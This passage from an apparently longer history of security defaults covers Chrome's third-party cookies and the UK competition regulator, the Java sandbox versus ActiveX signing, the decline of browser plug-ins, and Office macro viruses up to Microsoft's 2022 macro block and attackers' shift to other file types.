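| January 2020 | Announces that Chrome will drop third-party cookies within two years | |
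| January 2021 | | Opens its investigation |
| June 2021 | Moves the date to late 2023 | Consults on commitments offered by Google |
| February 2022 | | Accepts revised commitments |
| July 2022 | Moves the date to the second half of 2024 | |
| January 2024 | Blocks the cookies for 1% of users as a test | |
| July 2024 | Drops the phase-out and proposes to ask each user to choose | |
| September 2024 | | States that its concerns remain |
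| April 2025 | Drops the prompt as well | |
| October 2025 | Retires most of Privacy Sandbox | Releases Google from the commitments |

### Why a competition regulator objected to a privacy measure

Google makes Chrome and also sells advertising, both on its own sites and as a middleman for other people's. If Chrome blocks third-party cookies, ads.example can no longer connect the visits of the man with the running shoes. Google can still connect what he does on its own services, because its cookies are first-party there. An advertiser looking for runners then has a reason to move its budget from ads.example to Google.

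The CMA (2025) summarised its concerns in the decision that closed the case. Google was likely to be dominant in browsers, with Chrome accounting for around half or more of page views. Removing the cookies could stop rivals from tracking users while Google continued to do so. Moving auctions and measurement into Chrome could let Google favour its own advertising services in ways that outsiders could not check. Users might also have little say in how Chrome used their data.

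The digital rights group EFF, which had no sympathy for the advertising companies, similarly complained that Privacy Sandbox shifted control of tracking from third parties to Google. The regulator feared something close to what Anderson and Moore had expected, that dominant vendors would add security in forms that tie customers in.

Google committed to consulting the industry, developing the new tools under the oversight of the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator, not favouring its own advertising businesses, and limiting its own use of data once the cookies were gone. ING Bank, as monitoring trustee, checked its compliance with some of these commitments. The CMA did not forbid Google from blocking the cookies, and it never ruled on whether Google had broken the law.

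In May 2025, about two weeks after dropping the prompt, Google asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed this. Several argued that Google could change its mind again, or could steer people into Incognito, Chrome's private mode, which blocks third-party cookies. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove the cookies, and Google had confirmed in writing that it no longer had such a plan. The legal test was only whether the concerns still arose. Incognito accounted for less than 10% of page loads on Android and on Windows. The CMA released the commitments on 17 October 2025 but warned that it might look again if Google changed course, so any new attempt to tighten Chrome's default could lead to another case.

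### Why Google kept the cookies

Google's revenue could have given it a reason either to keep third-party cookies or to block them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advertisers spend $100 on independent websites and Google keeps $15 of it in fees. Blocking cookies makes those advertisements less valuable, so spending falls to $80 and Google's fees to $12. If advertisers move more than $3 of the missing $20 to Google's own pages, Google earns more overall. One respondent told the CMA that Google still had a commercial incentive to remove the cookies. The regulator did not dispute this, but replied that its concern had been about the announced plan, not the incentive.

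The influence of rivals' revenue is easier to trace. The Movement for an Open Web, an industry coalition, had complained to the CMA. When Google dropped the phase-out, the coalition's spokesman James Rosewell called this an admission that Google's "plan to enclose the Open Web has failed" (Fortune, 2024). DoubleClick could argue only that the 1997 default was bad for business. By 2021 the browser maker was also the advertising companies' largest competitor, so they could make the same complaint under competition law. Security vendors had already used a similar argument against Microsoft over Windows. The UK's privacy regulator was disappointed by Google's reversal and said that blocking the cookies would have been good for consumers. The two British authorities wanted different things from the same default, and only the CMA had binding commitments from Google.

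The substitutes were also weak. In tests that the CMA reviewed, websites earned materially less from advertising with Privacy Sandbox tools than with cookies. When Google retired most of the tools, Chavez (2025) cited their low adoption as a reason in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of the tools was already falling before that announcement. This decline is poor evidence about the tools' quality, because Google had said in July 2024 that third-party cookies would stay, and after that few companies had any reason to pay for a replacement. The earlier revenue tests are better evidence. Researchers had also shown that the tools had privacy problems, since Topics could help to re-identify people over time and trackers could extract information from Protected Audience.

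The weak substitutes and the regulator probably explain most of Google's decision to keep third-party cookies. Apple could block them without offering advertisers anything in return because it did not run a large business selling ads on other companies' websites. Google had promised not to distort competition, so it needed replacements that worked about as well for rivals as the cookies did, and it had none. Keeping the cookies also freed it from the commitments. There is no public record of Google's executives weighing revenue against privacy, so it is unknown how much the company's own income influenced the decision.

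### Chrome in late 2026

Third-party cookies still work in an ordinary Chrome window unless the user or an administrator blocks them. Plausible found no deadline for their removal in an August 2026 review, and Inferse's *Chrome Introduces New Privacy Settings* (2026), published in October, describes the same choice in Chrome's settings. Netscape adopted the same arrangement after RFC 2109, with third-party cookies on by default and a setting to turn them off.

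One part of Privacy Sandbox did catch on. *CHIPS* lets an embedded company ask for a separate cookie on each site where it appears, so the man would be 7319 on the news site and an unrelated number at the shoe shop. A chat window or shopping basket from an outside company still works, but that company can't use the cookie to connect the two visits. Grib and colleagues found such cookies on half of the sites they studied. But the restriction is optional, and 75% of the sites still used long-lasting third-party cookies without it.

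## Browser plug-ins

The same-origin policy and the rules on cookies govern what one website can learn from another. A *plug-in* is a program that a user adds to a browser so that pages can show things the browser cannot handle itself, which in the 1990s included video and most games. Plug-ins could do far more damage than websites, because Netscape's interface for them, later known as NPAPI, let them run as ordinary programs with all the user's permissions. A malicious plug-in could therefore delete the user's files.

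Users had to install a Netscape plug-in by hand, and knew that they were adding software. By 1996, two newer technologies meant that opening a web page could also run a stranger's program. Sun Microsystems' Java confined these programs, called *applets*, in a sandbox. Microsoft's *ActiveX* let programs run without such confinement once the user had accepted the publisher.

### Two ways to run a stranger's program

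When a web page included a Java applet, such as a small drawing program, the browser downloaded it and ran it inside Java's own software. Whenever the applet tried to do something risky, like opening a file, that software checked which code had led to the request and refused it if any of that code came from the network. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997) explain in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* that applets had no access to files and could connect only to the computer they had come from. The same rules applied to every applet, whoever wrote it.

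If the drawing program is an ActiveX *control*, the page contains a tag with the control's name and address. Internet Explorer downloads the control, checks for a digital signature and shows the user the signer's name. If she accepts, the browser loads the control into its own memory and runs it. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a control could scan the hard drive or turn off the computer, and most operating systems offered no easy way to audit what it had done.

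Internet Explorer 3 was fairly strict by default and refused any unsigned control. At the medium security setting it asked the user about them, and at the lowest it ran every control without asking.

### What a signature proves

Microsoft called its signing system *Authenticode*. A publisher bought a certificate from a company such as VeriSign, which checked the buyer's identity. In April 1997, the journalist Bingley reported that a certificate cost $20 a year for an individual and $400 for a company. To sign a program, the publisher computed a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and encrypted it with a private key. The browser decrypted the hash with the matching public key and compared it with a hash it computed from the program. If the two matched, nobody had changed the program since the holder of the private key signed it.

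This calculation doesn't depend on what the program does. A publisher can sign a program that wipes disks as easily as one that draws circles, and both run with the same powers once the user accepts them. In American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*, VeriSign's own chief executive, Stratton Sclavos, said that people shouldn't think of the certificates as providing security.

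Microsoft was relying on deterrence, since a publisher whose name is on a harmful program can expect complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in the RISKS Digest (1997), an online forum on computer failures, that the victim might not be able to tell which program did the damage. Suppose a user accepts a program signed by X, and seconds later her disk is wiped. X may be guilty, or a program she accepted from Y three days earlier may have been waiting. The evidence would have been erased with the rest of the disk, and an attacker who left the disk intact could have planted false evidence on it.

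A signature also doesn't protect against an honest publisher's mistakes. David Hopwood, a security consultant, described one in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (1997). IntraApp was a signed control that let a company's staff start programs by clicking icons on an internal web page. It read the list of programs from a file whose address the page specified. Any page on the internet could therefore call IntraApp with its own list, show a harmless icon, and run an attacker's program when the visitor clicked "Run". This made IntraApp a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used the user's powers to carry out a stranger's instructions. The control worked as its author intended, and Microsoft's online gallery offered a demonstration version for several months.

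Nobody could recall a flawed signed control once it was released. Its author could publish a corrected version, but Hopwood pointed out in the RISKS Digest that an attacker could keep the old one, with its signature intact, and serve it to anyone who did not yet have the new one.

### The Exploder control

On 17 June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, posted an ActiveX control called Exploder. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with the right power management, switched the machine off. By late August he had bought a VeriSign certificate and used it to sign the control. McLain said that he could have reformatted the disk instead, that ActiveX was fundamentally unsafe, and that people should use Netscape Navigator.

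Microsoft and VeriSign accused him of breaking the publishers' pledge not to sign malicious code. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission. But Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate was still valid, so Exploder went on turning off users' computers. Microsoft added the check in version 3.0.1.

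Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) defended the design on three grounds. First, the browser refused unsigned code by default, and anyone who encountered the signed Exploder control had proof of who had published it. Second, sandboxes were often the right approach, and Internet Explorer used one for Java, but richer programs had to go beyond the sandbox, which required some form of accountability. Third, Navigator 3.0 did not check signatures, so its users could not tell who had published a plug-in or whether someone had tampered with it.

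The last point was largely correct. Even the Princeton group, which was critical of ActiveX, wrote in a set of questions and answers later reposted as *Security Tradeoffs* (2010) that plug-ins had the same security model and deserved the same warnings. But Navigator's users found and installed plug-ins themselves, while Internet Explorer downloaded controls whenever a page called for them. The argument from accountability was weaker. McLain made it known that he had written Exploder, and it still shut down users' computers.

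### Commercial motive and technical need

Microsoft's executives were worried about Netscape and Java well before ActiveX appeared. In April 1995 Paul Maritz, a senior executive, described a feedback loop in a memo that the Department of Justice later used in its antitrust case against Microsoft. If Navigator won a large share of the market, publishers would design for its special features, which would bring it more users, until Netscape had a platform of its own and took revenue from Windows. Anderson published the same argument about platforms six years later. In August 1995 a colleague of Maritz, Chris Jones, wrote that "the real threat to our business is solutions like Java", according to the department's proposed findings.

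Bill Gates urged in a 1995 memo that OLE, Microsoft's technology for combining material from different programs, become the web's standard. *Two Years Ago Gates Dropped A Warhead That Is Still Exploding* (Seattle Times, 1997) names ActiveX as the result. In the summer of 1996, Gates told Wall Street analysts that Internet Explorer could reach a share of up to 40%; Netscape then had 70 to 80% (Clark, 1996, *Gates*). That September, he wrote to a colleague that he was losing sleep over Java because it could make competing operating systems easier to build (Tech Emails, *Bill Gates*).

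ActiveX gave developers a reason to stay with Windows. Microsoft (1996) promised that they could take full advantage of their existing investment in applications, tools and source code. ActiveX controls were OLE controls under a new name, with some changes for the internet, and hundreds of software vendors already supported them. Developers had written most of these controls for Windows in languages such as C++, and the controls had full access to the machine.

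These messages are stronger evidence of a commercial motive than anything in the history of CORS, because the people in charge were writing about rivals and revenue. The messages explain why Microsoft wanted ActiveX, but nobody mentions confinement in them. The lack of a sandbox probably came from Microsoft's decision to reuse components that would not have worked inside one.

The technical complaint about sandboxes was also real. Applets could not save or print a user's work. Wallach and colleagues, who had no wish to promote ActiveX, noted that nobody could write a replacement for a word processor under Java's rules. Wayne Gerdes, an engineer at NASA, gave two more examples in the RISKS Digest of what the sandbox prevented, which were calculations that send their results to other machines and searches across several remote databases. Microsoft's Brad Silverberg also argued in an open letter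 in February 1997 that the sandbox was too restrictive, and predicted that many Java programs would have to leave it too. Microsoft complained on its website that the sandbox kept users from running "exciting multimedia games".

Matt Welsh, then at Cambridge, disputed the premise, arguing that researchers had already built environments that confined programs while giving them elaborate graphics and access to devices and networks. Li Gong, Java's security architect, asked Microsoft how to set up Windows 95 so that a control could write to only one directory, but Windows 95 had no such feature. Janus, which had confined document viewers in 1996, depended on features of Solaris, a version of Unix.

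Confinement could also slow programs down. Wallach and colleagues found that a call between Windows components took 0.2 microseconds if both were in the same process and 230 if they were in separate ones. Java programs crossed trust boundaries about 30,000 times per second of computing, so separating the two sides in hardware would have made them seven to nine times slower. Java avoided this by enforcing its boundaries in software. Machine code could be confined in software too, although ActiveX did not do this. Wallach and colleagues cite a 1993 method that rewrites a compiled program so that it checks its own memory accesses, which makes it run 5 to 30% slower.

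Programs needed more access than the sandbox allowed, but few needed all the access ActiveX gave them. Microsoft had no ready-made way to offer something in between on Windows 95, and it was in too much of a hurry to wait for one.

### How applets left the sandbox

Sun and Netscape loosened their own rules within about a year of the ActiveX announcement. Version 1.1 of Sun's Java Development Kit (JDK), released in February 1997, let an applet run with the same rights as a local program if a party the user trusted had signed it. McGraw and Felten (1997) complained in *Plugs for Java's Security Holes* that users could not grant an applet only some of these rights, and that a victim could use the signature only to identify whom to blame.

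Netscape's version was more careful, requiring an applet to request each power it wanted. In an example from Garfinkel's *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges*, a game could ask to draw directly on the screen and write to its high-score file, and would get no access to the player's bank statements. Dan Wallach, a Princeton graduate student who had found several holes in Java, spent the summer of 1996 at Netscape and worked on this version with Felten and Netscape's Jim Roskind. Few users would understand a request for a particular hardware port, so the designers grouped requests into bundles with names like "typical game privileges".

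| Program | User's files | Network | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsigned Java applet | None | Only the computer it came from | Nobody; the limits are fixed |
| Signed applet, JDK 1.1 | All | Any computer | The user, once per signer |
| Applet in Netscape 4.0 | What the user grants | What the user grants | The user or employer, per privilege |
| ActiveX control | All | Any computer | The user, once per control or publisher |

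According to Hopwood, the first release of Netscape's system in practice offered only broad privileges. Sun later added its own fine-grained permissions in JDK 1.2, and *Going Beyond the Sandbox* (Gong, Mueller and colleagues, 1997) describes them.

Competition probably hastened these changes, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary demand. Wallach and colleagues wrote that many developers found the sandbox too inflexible for "real" applications. Those developers could now turn to ActiveX, which would have made their complaints more pressing. Unsigned applets still ran in the sandbox by default.

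Netscape also hoped to gain customers by being stricter than Microsoft. Garfinkel expected Netscape's privileges to give security-conscious organisations a compelling reason to abandon Internet Explorer. But Microsoft had most of the browser market by the end of 1998, as MacManus recounts in *1996*. Because Microsoft was giving its browser away with Windows, Netscape's defeat is poor evidence of how much customers cared about confinement.

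### Unsafe controls

In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers in Hamburg, demonstrated a hostile control on German television. The control checked for Quicken, a personal finance program, and if it was installed, added a payment to the list that Quicken would next send to the bank. Microsoft replied that the control was unsigned and that the default setting would have blocked it. Silverberg's letter advised users to be as cautious on the internet as in the physical world.

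Users were poorly equipped to follow that advice. Felten liked to say that people given a choice between dancing pigs and security would pick the pigs every time, and he and Gary McGraw repeat the remark in *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, a chapter of Securing Java. When they wrote it in 1999, they knew of serious ActiveX attacks outside the laboratory but did not think they were widespread.

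In 2001 an impostor deceived VeriSign into issuing certificates in Microsoft's name. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that a program signed with them would appear to come from Microsoft and, if the user approved it, could do anything the user could do. The remedy for a bad signer was to revoke its certificates, but five years after Exploder this still did not work. Browsers could not check whether VeriSign had revoked these certificates, because the certificates did not include the address where a browser should look.

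By then makers of advertising and spying software were using ActiveX dialogues to get onto people's computers, and a page could display the dialogue again each time the visitor refused. Microsoft tightened the default in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. When a page tried to install a control, the browser now showed a thin bar at the top of the window, and nothing happened unless the user clicked it. In 2006, Internet Explorer 7 also disabled most of the controls already on the machine until the user approved them. Clicking the bar still led to a dialogue where the user had to decide whether to trust the control's publisher. Platt's 2005 magazine column *Trustworthy Software* called that question useless, because someone who has just discovered a publisher through a search engine cannot know whether to trust it.

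### Java and Flash exploits

The sandbox failed too, because of programming errors. By January 1997, McGraw and Felten had counted eight serious flaws in Java, and the Princeton group had used all of them to break into a test machine. An attacker who found such a flaw only needed a user to visit his page, without a signature or a click on "yes".

Fifteen years later criminals were exploiting these flaws on a large scale. The security company Kaspersky attributed half of the exploit attacks it detected in 2012 to holes in Java. Cisco put Java's share of web exploits in 2013 at 91%. In the spring of 2012 a program called Flashback infected more than 600,000 Macs, partly through a hole in Java. Oracle, which had bought Sun, had repaired the hole for Windows in February, but Apple did not repair it for the Mac until April. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people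 to disable Java in their browsers.

As users and browser makers turned Java off, attackers moved to Adobe's Flash plug-in. Like Java, Flash restricted what a downloaded game could do. But the plug-in itself was a large native program, and a malicious file could exploit a memory error to take it over. The security firm Recorded Future counted the flaws that criminals' ready-made attack kits used most in 2015 and found that eight of the top ten were in Flash.

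These figures measure attacks, not how much money or data the victims lost, but they still rule out a simple ranking of the two designs. Java's sandbox was the better idea, but it was complicated, and Java was installed on nearly every computer, often in an out-of-date version.

### South Korea

South Korea came to depend on ActiveX more than any other country, and it began with regulation. In the late 1990s, US export rules allowed only weak encryption in browsers sold abroad. A Korean government agency developed a stronger cipher called SEED, but browsers did not include it, so Korean banks had to supply it as an add-on. The state also accredited digital certificates that customers used to sign their payments, and these needed extra software too. Once Netscape lost the market, supporting only ActiveX was the cheapest choice.

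Banks, shops and government offices then built their websites around Internet Explorer. Customers might have to accept several controls before paying a bill, which encouraged them to click "yes" out of habit. Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in January 2007, handled controls more strictly. Many Korean banking sites stopped working on it, and officials advised people to delay upgrading. Korea's dependence on Microsoft's older software had the unusual effect of slowing its move to a safer version from the same company.

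In 2014, after complaints that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the heroine's coat online, the government stopped requiring the accredited certificates for card purchases of 300,000 won (then about $280) or more. The certificates lost their special legal status in December 2020. Meanwhile, many sites had replaced their controls with security programs that customers install separately, and these have much the same access to the computer. In 2025, researchers led by the Korean university KAIST reported 19 vulnerabilities in such programs.

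### What made removal affordable

People used plug-ins mainly because browsers could not play video, draw animations or store much data. Browsers gradually gained these abilities through a group of standards known as HTML5. A site could then play video without requiring visitors to get extra software from Adobe, and the browser could run the new features under its own restrictions.

Apple was the first large platform maker to refuse Flash. The iPhone came out in 2007 without it, and in April 2010 Steve Jobs defended the decision in an open letter, *Thoughts on Flash*. He cited Flash's security record, crashes on the Mac and battery life, but said the most important reason was that Apple did not want developers to depend on another company's layer of software. If they did, they could not use new features of the phone until Adobe supported them. Refusing Flash served both Apple's security and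 its control over developers, so it is not possible to tell from the letter which mattered more.

The iPhone's popularity gave publishers a commercial reason to replace Flash. Sites that relied on Flash lost their iPhone visitors, so publishers paid for HTML5 versions, which also worked on other devices. In November 2011 Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers, and in 2015 YouTube made HTML5 video its default.

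Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop NPAPI, Netscape's old plug-in interface, which it blamed for hangs, crashes and security incidents. By Google's count, 15% of Chrome's users had launched Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash, in the month before the announcement, and 8.9% had launched Java. A little over a year later the figures were 11% and 3.7%. Chrome turned NPAPI off by default in April 2015 and removed it that September.

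Those percentages are much higher than any Google accepted when it withdrew `document.domain`, even allowing for the different units. However, plug-ins also harmed Google, because users whose browser froze were likely to blame Chrome. Google also exempted Flash, the most widely used plug-in. It had worked with Adobe to move Flash to a newer interface with a sandbox, and it continued to ship Flash with Chrome.

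Adobe and the main browser makers phased out Flash only after its use had fallen sharply. According to Google, about 80% of Chrome's desktop users visited a page with Flash each day in 2014, but only 17% did by July 2017. That month, Adobe and the browser makers announced that Adobe would end support on 31 December 2020, which gave site owners more than three years to convert their material. The player blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. Oracle had already dropped the Java plug-in from Java 11 in 2018.

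ActiveX has lasted longest, because companies built internal systems and documents on it. Microsoft left it out of the Edge browser in 2015 but kept Internet Explorer available for old sites, and later gave Edge a compatibility mode that still runs ActiveX controls. Controls also work inside Office documents, where they pose some of the same dangers as macros. Office used to show a prompt letting users choose whether to enable them, but in April 2025 Microsoft began turning them off without asking in the Microsoft 365 subscription versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio for Windows. Users can turn them back on unless their employer has locked the setting.

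## Macros in Office documents

A *macro* is a small program that travels inside a document and runs in Word, Excel or another Office application. Ducklin (2022), a writer at the security company Sophos, gives the example of a firm that uses one to stop staff from accidentally printing documents labelled "confidential" (*At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*). Like an ActiveX control on a web page, a macro could do nearly anything that the person who opened the file could do.

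Until the mid-1990s, people knew that a program from a stranger might damage the computer, but a document seemed safe to open because it only contained text for Word to display. Macros removed that distinction by letting documents carry code. When Word opened a document, it ran any macro named AutoOpen without asking the user. A macro named FilePrint ran when the user chose the print command.

Suppose a woman opens an infected Word document. Its AutoOpen macro copies itself into Word's global template, a file that Word loads every time it starts. The macro is now active in everything she writes and copies itself into her next report. When she emails the report to a colleague and he opens it, his copy of Word becomes infected too, although neither of them has knowingly run a program.

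Word ran macros from the start, so, as with third-party cookies, there was no strict default for Microsoft to loosen.

### Why Microsoft left macros on

Microsoft (1999) described macros as a way for customers and developers to extend Office. The macro languages belonged to the BASIC family, which was designed for beginners, so an accountant could automate a monthly report without hiring a programmer. In 1997 the main Office programs adopted a common macro language, *Visual Basic for Applications* (VBA). Companies came to use it for stock lists, client reports and financial models. A company that wanted to leave Office had to rewrite its macros too, which strengthened the lock-in that Anderson described.

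Most users never needed VBA, but they could not leave it out when installing Office or reliably turn it off later. According to Ducklin, the security industry spent years asking Microsoft to change this, and Microsoft always refused. It argued that customers and reviewers judge a product by what it does when first installed, so if VBA were off by default, Office would get a reputation as a cheap package without macros, and more aggressive competitors would benefit.

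This argument follows the same reasoning as the two-vendor model. It is good evidence of commercial pressure because it concerns rivals and this particular default, but it is second-hand. Ducklin was recalling it years later, works for a company that sells antivirus protection, and admitted to simplifying it enormously.

Compatibility mattered too. VBA replaced Excel's older macro language, known as *Excel 4.0* or XLM, after only a year, but Microsoft kept XLM so that old spreadsheets would still work. In *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*, ThreatDown accepts that reason for keeping XLM but asks why Microsoft left it on for everyone when so few people used it. Microsoft added a setting to restrict these macros in July 2021 and later made the restriction the default.

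### From Concept to "Enable Content"

The risk of macro viruses was known before anyone exploited it. Researchers had described one for the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 before the early 1990s, according to the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1995). In 1995 an unknown programmer released Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely. It did little damage, but *Trapping the World's Most Prevalent Viruses* reports that within months people were encountering it more than three times as often as Form, previously the most common virus. Microsoft accidentally spread Concept on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware makers for testing Windows 95. One of its product managers called the virus "a wake-up call" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, though the company elsewhere called it a "prank macro".

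At that point a user only had to open a document to run a stranger's code. Microsoft soon offered a free tool that warned about suspicious documents and could open them without their macros (Microsoft's *Macro Virus Protection Tool for the Macintosh* (1995) describes the Mac version), but people had to find and install it. Office 97 had a built-in warning, on by default, that asked users whether to enable or disable macros when they opened a document containing them, so running a stranger's code now took one more click.

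Melissa showed how little that click protected people. It began spreading on 26 March 1999 in emails that read "Here is that document you asked for ... don't show anyone else ;-)". According to CERT/CC (1999), if the recipient opened the attachment and enabled macros, Melissa first lowered Word's security settings so that no warning would appear again. It then emailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read, so recipients got the message from someone they knew. It also infected Word's global template. Sometimes the attachment was one of the victim's own documents, which could leak private information.

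The extra traffic overwhelmed mail servers, and reported damage reached $1.1 billion, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). A related Excel virus, Papa, followed within days, with an email that told people to disregard the macro warning.

Word 2000 had three security levels for macros. At Low, Word ran every macro. At Medium, it asked the user before running them, as Word 97 had done. At High, it ignored macros without asking unless they carried a digital signature from a source the user trusted, so the user had to lower the setting to run a stranger's unsigned macro.

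Later versions replaced these levels with a default called "Disable all macros with notification". This was looser than High, because the notification was a bar with an "Enable Content" button that ran the macro in one click. From 2010, Office also opened files from the internet in Protected View, a restricted read-only mode, so the user had to click "Enable Editing" before "Enable Content".

Macro attacks had become rare by then, but they returned in the early 2010s. Criminals had realised that a macro could simply download a more capable program and start it. They also found that they could get people through the warnings by asking. They put a picture in the document, often with an arrow pointing at the button, explaining that the invoice or court summons would appear once the reader had clicked. Check Point found that tens of thousands of people complied. By about 2016, macros accounted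 for 98% of the threats aimed at Office that Microsoft detected in its email protection service for businesses. (These were detections, not successful infections.)

Microsoft responded in Office 2016 by letting administrators block macros in files from the internet, and ordinary users could not click past the block. The option was off by default except in Windows 10 S, a restricted edition of Windows where Office blocked these macros from the start. Microsoft therefore had a working strict default several years before it gave one to most customers.

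### The 2022 block and the Mark of the Web

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would turn on the macro block for everyone using Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access or Visio on Windows. The block depends on the *Mark of the Web*, a label that Windows attaches to a file from an untrusted location, such as a download or an email attachment. The label includes a number for the file's source, and 3 means the internet.

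According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, when someone opens a marked file, Office runs its macros if the file is in a folder that the user or employer has designated as trusted, or if the macros carry a trusted publisher's signature. Otherwise it follows the employer's policy. If there is no policy, Office runs the macros only if the user had enabled them in that file before the change. If not, it blocks them and displays a red warning with no "Enable Content" button.

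A user can still run the macros by saving the file, right-clicking it, choosing Properties, ticking "Unblock" and opening it again. A criminal can explain those steps in a picture too, but the victim has more time to become suspicious.

All but three of the dates below come from Microsoft's documentation and notices. The date of 6 June comes from the news site The Stack (2022), and the date of 30 June comes from The Verge, as repeated in APH Networks' *Microsoft rolls back blocking Office VBA macros by default*. The exchange of 6 July is in *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), from No Longer Set, a blog for Office programmers.

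| Date in 2022 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 February | Microsoft announces the block |
| 12 April | The block starts reaching users of the preview version |
| 6 June | It reaches the Current Channel, the default stream of updates |
| 30 June | Microsoft reverses the change without announcing it |
| 6 July | A customer asks about it, and a Microsoft employee confirms the rollback |
| 7 July | Microsoft tells administrators that it is rolling back the change "based on feedback" |
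| 20 July | Microsoft announces that it is resuming |
| 27 July | The block starts returning to the Current Channel |

### Who objected

The rollback became public because Vince Hardwick, who sold software built on VBA, could not reproduce the new warning and asked about it in the comments under Microsoft's announcement. Nine minutes later, Angela Robertson of Microsoft confirmed the rollback and apologised that the company had started it before giving notice.

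The people complaining in the thread could no longer do their ordinary work. One had built a spreadsheet on an office server so that co-workers could update stock records. After the update, its macros no longer ran, the "Unblock" box was missing, and Excel would not accept the server's address as trusted (Security Boulevard's *STUPID Microsoft U-Turn* (2022) reprints the comment). Another wrote that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode" under a system that only large companies had the staff to manage.

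*Office macro security* (Ducklin, 2022) reports that many of those affected used cloud storage, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. They thought of these folders as internal, but Windows could treat files from them as coming from the internet. The Mark of the Web records where a file came from, which doesn't reliably show whether a colleague wrote it.

Security specialists were angry about the reversal. Eva Galperin of EFF said she had lost track of how many campaigns against civil society had used macros to install malware. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, called the block the most effective change Microsoft could have made, and gave the Office team credit for trying. Hardwick was annoyed because he had just paid for a certificate to sign his macros so that they would work under the new rule.

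Microsoft declined to explain the feedback. Commenters on Reddit speculated, without evidence, that a very large customer had threatened to cancel its subscriptions. Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022) doubted that big customers were responsible, because their administrators could already switch the block off by policy, and guessed that a serious bug was the cause. But smaller firms may not have had that option. Microsoft says the policies work only with its enterprise subscription, not with the one for small businesses. This restriction fits the complaints in the thread better than either guess does.

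Microsoft's next steps also suggest that confusion was a large part of the problem. It had promised "additional changes to enhance usability", but its notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2022) listed only changes to the instructions, which now explained what to do about files on SharePoint or a shared network drive. The original instructions had wrongly told users to clear the "Unblock" box when they needed to tick it. Microsoft corrected this after a reader pointed it out, as a participant recounts in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft dont give up on this please*.

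The episode is fairly weak evidence of commercial pressure. Paying customers complained and Microsoft gave way within weeks, but there is no record of anyone at the company discussing lost sales. Microsoft also restored the strict default three weeks after the confirmation, while some customers were still unhappy. One of them, whose business produced Excel reports for clients, later wrote under Microsoft's announcement that the clients complained about the block every day. By 2022 a company like that had few easy alternatives to Office, so Microsoft could annoy it with less risk of losing its business than in the 1990s.

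### What attackers did instead

Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of macro-enabled attachments in email attacks analysed by the security company Proofpoint fell by about 66%, while campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% (*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, 2022).

A *container file*, such as a ZIP archive or a disc image, holds other files. In 2022, if a criminal emailed a disc image containing a spreadsheet with a malicious macro, Windows put the Mark of the Web on the image but not on the spreadsheet inside, so the victim saw the old bar with its "Enable Content" button. Criminals could also leave out the macro and put a harmful program in the container, along with a shortcut that started it. Campaigns with shortcuts increased by 1,675%, though apparently from a very low starting point.

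The block cannot have caused most of the fall in macros. By the end of June it had been in the Current Channel for less than four weeks, and many companies were on slower update schedules that did not include it until October 2022 or January 2023. Proofpoint argues that criminals changed methods early, in response to Microsoft's announcements about Excel 4.0 macros in October 2021 and VBA in February 2022. This is plausible, since more than half of the 15 groups it saw using disc images started after January 2022. But a few large groups can shift the totals. For example, the use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the malware Emotet sent more campaigns that month.

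If Proofpoint is right, the criminals' response to Microsoft's announcement is good evidence that defaults matter. Administrators had been able to impose the same block since 2016, and Microsoft recommended it, yet criminals still found macros worth using. They began to abandon macros when Microsoft said it would block them by default.

It is harder to tell whether those people became safer, because Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infections, and much of the effort evidently went into other kinds of file. Check Point Research had argued in February 2022 that a block could help even if criminals found ways around it, because the workarounds cost money and some small-time criminals would give up. Proofpoint's data show that the well-organised groups adapted, but don't measure how many others stopped.

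### Macros in 2025 and 2026

The block was still in place in mid-2026. Microsoft had extended it to Publisher in 2023 and Project in 2024, but not to Office on the Mac. The University of Michigan's help page *Unblocking Excel Spreadsheets With Macros* shows users running into it in a 2025 version of Excel.

The exceptions are broad. Files that the OneDrive app syncs to a computer get no Mark of the Web, and neither do files that users open from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App". An intruder who can add files to a company's shared folder can therefore still reach its staff with a macro. *Restrict Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) Macros*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls the default a decent first line of defence but warns that attackers can get around it.

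Microsoft has also closed off some of attackers' alternatives to macros. Excel now blocks untrusted XLL files, which are add-ins containing ordinary program code. Microsoft's Alemayehu explains in *Block untrusted XLL add-ins by default* that criminals were using these files to spread malware. By 2025 many attackers were using ClickFix, which needs no document. A web page tells the visitor to fix a supposed fault by pasting a command into Windows and running it.

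## Windows: administrator prompts and access to the kernel

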